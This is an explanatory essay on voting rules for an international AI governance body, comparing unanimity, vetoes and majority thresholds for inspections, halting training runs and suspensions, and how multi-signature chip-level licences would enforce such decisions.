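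Forethought prefers its project to a UN-led one because it thinks a smaller coalition is more feasible, would make fewer concessions to authoritarian governments, and is less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council. It acknowledges that a UN project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, and that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. It describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

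Whether the concern about the Security Council applies depends on how the UN project would work. The project could, like the IAEA, take most decisions by majority vote and need the Security Council only for penalties.

### An agency under the UN

In 2024 an advisory body appointed by Guterres considered recommending a UN agency for AI but decided it was too early. It recommended the scientific panel and the dialogue instead. It said governments might need an institution with powers to monitor and enforce rules if the risks became more serious.

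A group of experts went further in a 2025 report to an association of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. Jerome Glenn, who heads a network of futures researchers called the Millennium Project, led the group, and its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They proposed a special session of the Assembly on AGI, a treaty setting out general duties, a system for certifying that AI systems are safe, and a study of how to create a UN agency. They suggested the IAEA as a possible model but acknowledged that AGI would be much harder to govern than nuclear energy.

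The group did not choose a voting rule for the agency. A majority of UN members can call a special session, so no permanent member could stop the Assembly from discussing the plan. But the treaty and the agency could bind only the states that joined. If either the United States or China refused to join, many of the most advanced AI developers would be outside the agency's control.

If both joined an agency modelled on the IAEA, smaller states would have a vote on whether either had broken the rules, a vote MIRI's November draft does not give them. But any penalties that needed the Security Council's approval could still be vetoed.

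## Which voting rule would suit which decision of an AI body?

An AI body would have to make several kinds of decision, and a voting rule that is safe for one can be dangerous for another. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten states set up a body to control the training of the most powerful AI models. A and B are the two leading AI powers, and C to J are smaller states. Nobody abstains, and the body votes on five motions:

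1. Inspect a data centre in A, which may be hiding a secret training run. A and its ally C vote against.
2. Halt a training run in B, because the model has shown worrying abilities. B and three states that depend on its models vote against.
3. Lift a halt on another of B's runs, after experts find that the alarm was false. Only E votes against, and it would change its vote if B sold it more chips.
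4. Lower the limit on how much computing anyone may use to train a model. A and B are in favour, since they already have large models. Four smaller states that hope to catch up vote against.
5. Suspend C's vote because it hid some of its chips. C and its ally D vote against.

Under the leaders' veto, a motion needs six votes and fails if A or B votes against it. A two-thirds rule requires seven votes. Under the reversed rule, a motion goes ahead unless eight members vote against it.

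| Motion | Votes for and against | Unanimity rule | Leaders' veto | Two-thirds | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect A's data centre | 8–2 | No inspection | No inspection | Inspection | Inspection |
| Halt B's run | 6–4 | Run continues | Run continues | Run continues | Run stops |
| Lift a halt on B | 9–1 | Halt stays | Halt ends | Halt ends | Halt ends |
| Lower the training limit | 6–4 | Limit stays | Limit falls | Limit stays | Limit falls |
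| Suspend C's vote | 8–2 | C keeps its vote | C loses its vote | C loses its vote | C loses its vote |

Unanimity defeats all five motions, while the reversed rule lets all five through and would do so even if only three members supported them. Neither rule is always the cautious choice. Unanimity leaves A's data centre unseen and lets B's worrying run continue, but it also keeps a harmless run shut down.

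### Starting and stopping

A veto lets one member block a training run that needs the body's permission, but it also lets one member keep a run going if the run may continue until the body halts it. A government that fears dangerous AI should therefore want a veto over permission and want no member to have one over halts.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds. The United States and China can each veto the start of a supervised run, and the technical body can pause a run if the model behaves worryingly, until the body considers it safe to continue. Since each government can also veto the body's decisions, either could apparently cancel a pause on its own run.

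Members can also make honest mistakes. Suppose each of the ten members judges a run correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If permission requires unanimity, a dangerous run almost never gets through, but only 35% of harmless ones do. If permission takes seven votes, 99% of harmless runs get through, along with about one dangerous run in 110,000. Unanimity is much worse for halts, because the members would stop only 35% of dangerous runs, compared with 99% if seven votes were enough.

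The members would probably rely on the same test results, so a model that fooled one of them might fool them all. That weakens the case for any voting rule as a safeguard, but it doesn't justify requiring unanimity for halts.

If a halt is easy to order, rivals could use it for sabotage. If six votes were enough, A and five allies could stop every run in B. Keeping halts short and limiting repeats would reduce the damage. Scher and colleagues limit short-notice inspections in a similar way, to at most 20 a year in each country unless the council changes the number.

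The reversed rule, similar to the one for chemical weapons, is a good candidate for inspections because a mistaken inspection usually does less harm than a missed violation. However, the objection that inspectors could steal secrets is stronger for AI than for chemicals, because a data centre may contain a model worth billions of dollars and nobody can take back a stolen copy. Controls on what inspectors can see and remove would reduce this risk.

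The accused state also shouldn't be able to delay an inspection by rejecting the inspectors. Scher and colleagues require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team. Unless the two sides agree on a list of inspectors in advance, this gives the accused a second way to block the inspection.

### Lifting a halt

Requiring unanimity to lift a halt guards against haste. A government that has spent heavily on a training run will want to restart it, and its friends may agree before anyone understands what went wrong. But in the third motion, the halt continues because E wants chips, even though the alarm was false and nine members accept this. E loses little by waiting, so a mistaken halt could become permanent.

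How much this matters depends on what the members have stopped. Delaying one run is a minor loss if restarting it might cause an irreversible disaster. But Scher and colleagues would let their technical body pause a whole class of training runs, which could include useful medical or scientific work.

The body could instead let halts expire after, say, thirty days unless members renewed them. This would keep a mistaken halt from becoming permanent, but it would also help a government that wanted to restart a dangerous run. If renewal took seven votes, B would need only three allies to let the halt lapse.

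A better compromise might be to require six votes to impose a halt and seven to lift it. Keeping a halt in place would then take four members. They could still be wrong, but E could no longer sell its consent, because the other nine wouldn't need it.

### The cost of waiting

Delay matters more in AI than in most subjects international bodies handle. If methods keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a fixed training limit becomes about 1.7 times looser during six months of negotiation. The EU's AI Act has the same problem. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations have high-impact capabilities. The Act allows this threshold to be changed but has no formula for changing it automatically.

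Requiring everyone's consent also tends to produce looser rules. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a new restriction then passes only if the member most willing to take risks accepts it. The larger the group, the more willing to take risks that member is likely to be.

The ten states could avoid some of this delay by agreeing at the start that the limit will fall by 9% a month, roughly the pace of the assumed improvement, unless seven members vote to suspend the next reduction. Nobody could then keep the limit loose by dragging out the talks. But the schedule would rest on a forecast. After two years the limit would be about a tenth of its original level, and if progress had slowed, it would forbid much harmless work.

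Fast decisions can also be unfair. In the fourth motion, the leaders' veto lets A and B lower the limit with the support of four smaller states. A and B keep the large models they have already trained, while the four opponents lose their chance to catch up. A two-thirds rule would protect those four. So would a rule requiring the consent of A, B and five of the eight smaller states, since only four of the eight support the motion.

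### Accused members and their friends

In the fifth motion, excluding C from the vote on its own suspension is not enough under unanimity, because its ally D can still veto the motion. The body could exclude D as well, but someone would have to decide which alliances disqualify a member from voting. A majority could then exclude any member that disagreed with it by calling that member an accomplice.

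Even barring only the accused member from voting can be dangerous. Suppose six of ten members want to silence the other four, and a suspension needs two-thirds of the members voting. With all ten voting, six votes are too few. If the first target cannot vote in its own case, only nine members vote, and six is exactly two-thirds. Once suspended, that member loses its vote, so only eight vote on the next target, and six votes are again enough. The six could suspend all four opponents, one at a time.

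The body can close this loophole by requiring seven votes in favour, however many members it excludes. Seven votes would also be enough to suspend C without excluding D, because one ally could no longer block the vote. Lowering the threshold seems better than keeping unanimity and arguing about whom to exclude.

This works less well if the accused is a leading power or its close ally. If A has a veto over suspensions, it can protect C no matter how many other members vote to suspend C. If A were excluded from cases about itself, B would have the only veto in them, and A is unlikely to accept that unless it gets the same advantage in cases about B.

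### What would the leading powers accept?

The two-thirds rule looks attractive in the table, but A might never join a body that could use it to send inspectors into A's data centres. It could also join and leave after losing a vote. Aarne and Petrie model a similar choice, in which two rivals must decide whether to keep an agreement or race to develop AI. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1, and the value of losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. A government does better by keeping the agreement if:

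value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a government should break the agreement only if it thinks moving first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning.

The voting rule affects what membership is worth, and so whether a member stays. Suppose A expects to lose important votes and values membership at 0.8. It would leave if it put its chance of winning the race above 59%. If a veto raised the value to 1.1, A would stay unless it put that chance above 81%. These values are invented, and the model probably makes racing look too unattractive because it treats defeat by a rival as just as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this weakness.

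A leading power's threat to stay out does not justify a veto over everything. The great powers used a similar threat in 1945 to get a veto that covered mediation as well as force. A has a strong reason to want a veto over amendments to the treaty, which could impose new duties on it. It has less reason to insist on a veto over inspections if B must accept them too, since A wants to know what B is doing.

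The smaller states may also have some bargaining power. Forethought suggests that countries essential to the chip industry could threaten to withhold equipment from the United States, or to supply China, unless they got a share of control. It thinks such threats would be more plausible if governments believed AI was about to become vastly more powerful.

### Building the rule into the chips

In an ordinary institution, a government can lose a vote and ignore the result. Some researchers want to make that harder by having AI chips enforce the rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes a speculative version in which chips would start a job only after several parties had approved it cryptographically, and compares it to the electronic locks on nuclear weapons.

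Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could, for example, block a training run that exceeded a limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out how members would change the rules:

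1. Each member has a secret key, and the processor stores a matching public key that can verify its signature.
2. Members that support new rules sign them with their secret keys.
3. The processor checks the signatures, ignoring duplicates and unknown signers.
4. If enough members have signed, the processor accepts the new rules.

The number of signatures required could vary with the decision. In the ten-state body, seven might be enough to move the training limit within an agreed range, while a new kind of restriction might need all ten. But an update can also change who may sign, and if seven signatures were enough for that, seven members could delete the keys of the other three.

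Aarne and Petrie focus on a version in which a few major states or blocs must all sign, so each has a veto, though smaller states might share one key. Their main argument for the veto is that it prevents abuse. Without it, the other states could write a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one country. They also expect major states to demand a veto.

They acknowledge that letting a large majority overrule one state could prevent that state from becoming too powerful. Governments might accept this if, as Buchanan and Tullock assumed, they did not know which of them would be overruled. But A and B can make a good guess about who that would be.

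Requiring every signature also creates a serious security problem. If A secretly found a way to free its own chips from the rules, it could refuse to sign the update that repaired the flaw. It would then be the only state able to train whatever it liked. Requiring fewer signatures for repairs would help, though members might disagree about whether an update was a repair or a new restriction.

### When signatures are missing

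The rules in the chips would expire, perhaps every three months, so that owners had to install new versions. If the members could not agree on the next version, all the chips might lock. A rule requiring every member's signature would therefore let one state threaten to shut down the whole industry unless it got what it wanted.

Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. Each major power would keep its veto over new rules but could no longer switch everything off by blocking an extension. If an extension needed too few signatures, though, a group could approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

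Aarne and Petrie also consider keeping the ability to shut everything down, so that AI development would continue only with the consent of every major power. They think the global risks could justify this. A country that was falling behind could use its veto to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement would be more workable if it covered chips used for research, while chips running existing AI services could continue under simpler rules.

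Petrie and colleagues call those simpler rules a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. A chip would return to this ruleset when its current rules expired. The chip could still work in a small cluster, or run models that governments had already approved as safe. A hold-out could then stop advanced research, but could not stop every hospital or business from using AI.

The baseline must be permanent to provide this protection, so members could not reliably correct a mistake in it. A developer could ignore the body if the baseline allowed too much, and losing a vote would be almost as bad as having no chips if it allowed too little. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being confined to the baseline indefinitely, because it would keep them out of the most advanced research.

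Petrie and colleagues explain that a chip's owner can block any "stop" signal before it reaches the chip. A remote off-switch is therefore reliable only if the chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running. The number of signatures required to renew the licence determines who can stop the chip.

| Signatures needed on a licence | Members that can stop the chip by refusing to sign |
|---|---|
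| Any one of ten | All ten together |
| Seven of ten | Any four |
| All ten | Any one |

Requiring every member to sign each licence would make a halt very easy, since any member could refuse, whereas unanimity in an ordinary council makes a halt very hard. The halt would take effect only when the current licence expired, so if licences lasted three months, a dangerous run could continue for up to three months after a member decided to stop it. Shorter licences would allow a faster halt but leave less time to settle a dispute before useful work stopped.

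None of this is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such limits, and another four years to get them into enough chips. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries, making the limits harder to impose. A body founded before the limits are in place would have to rely on inspectors, ordinary votes and governments' willingness to comply.
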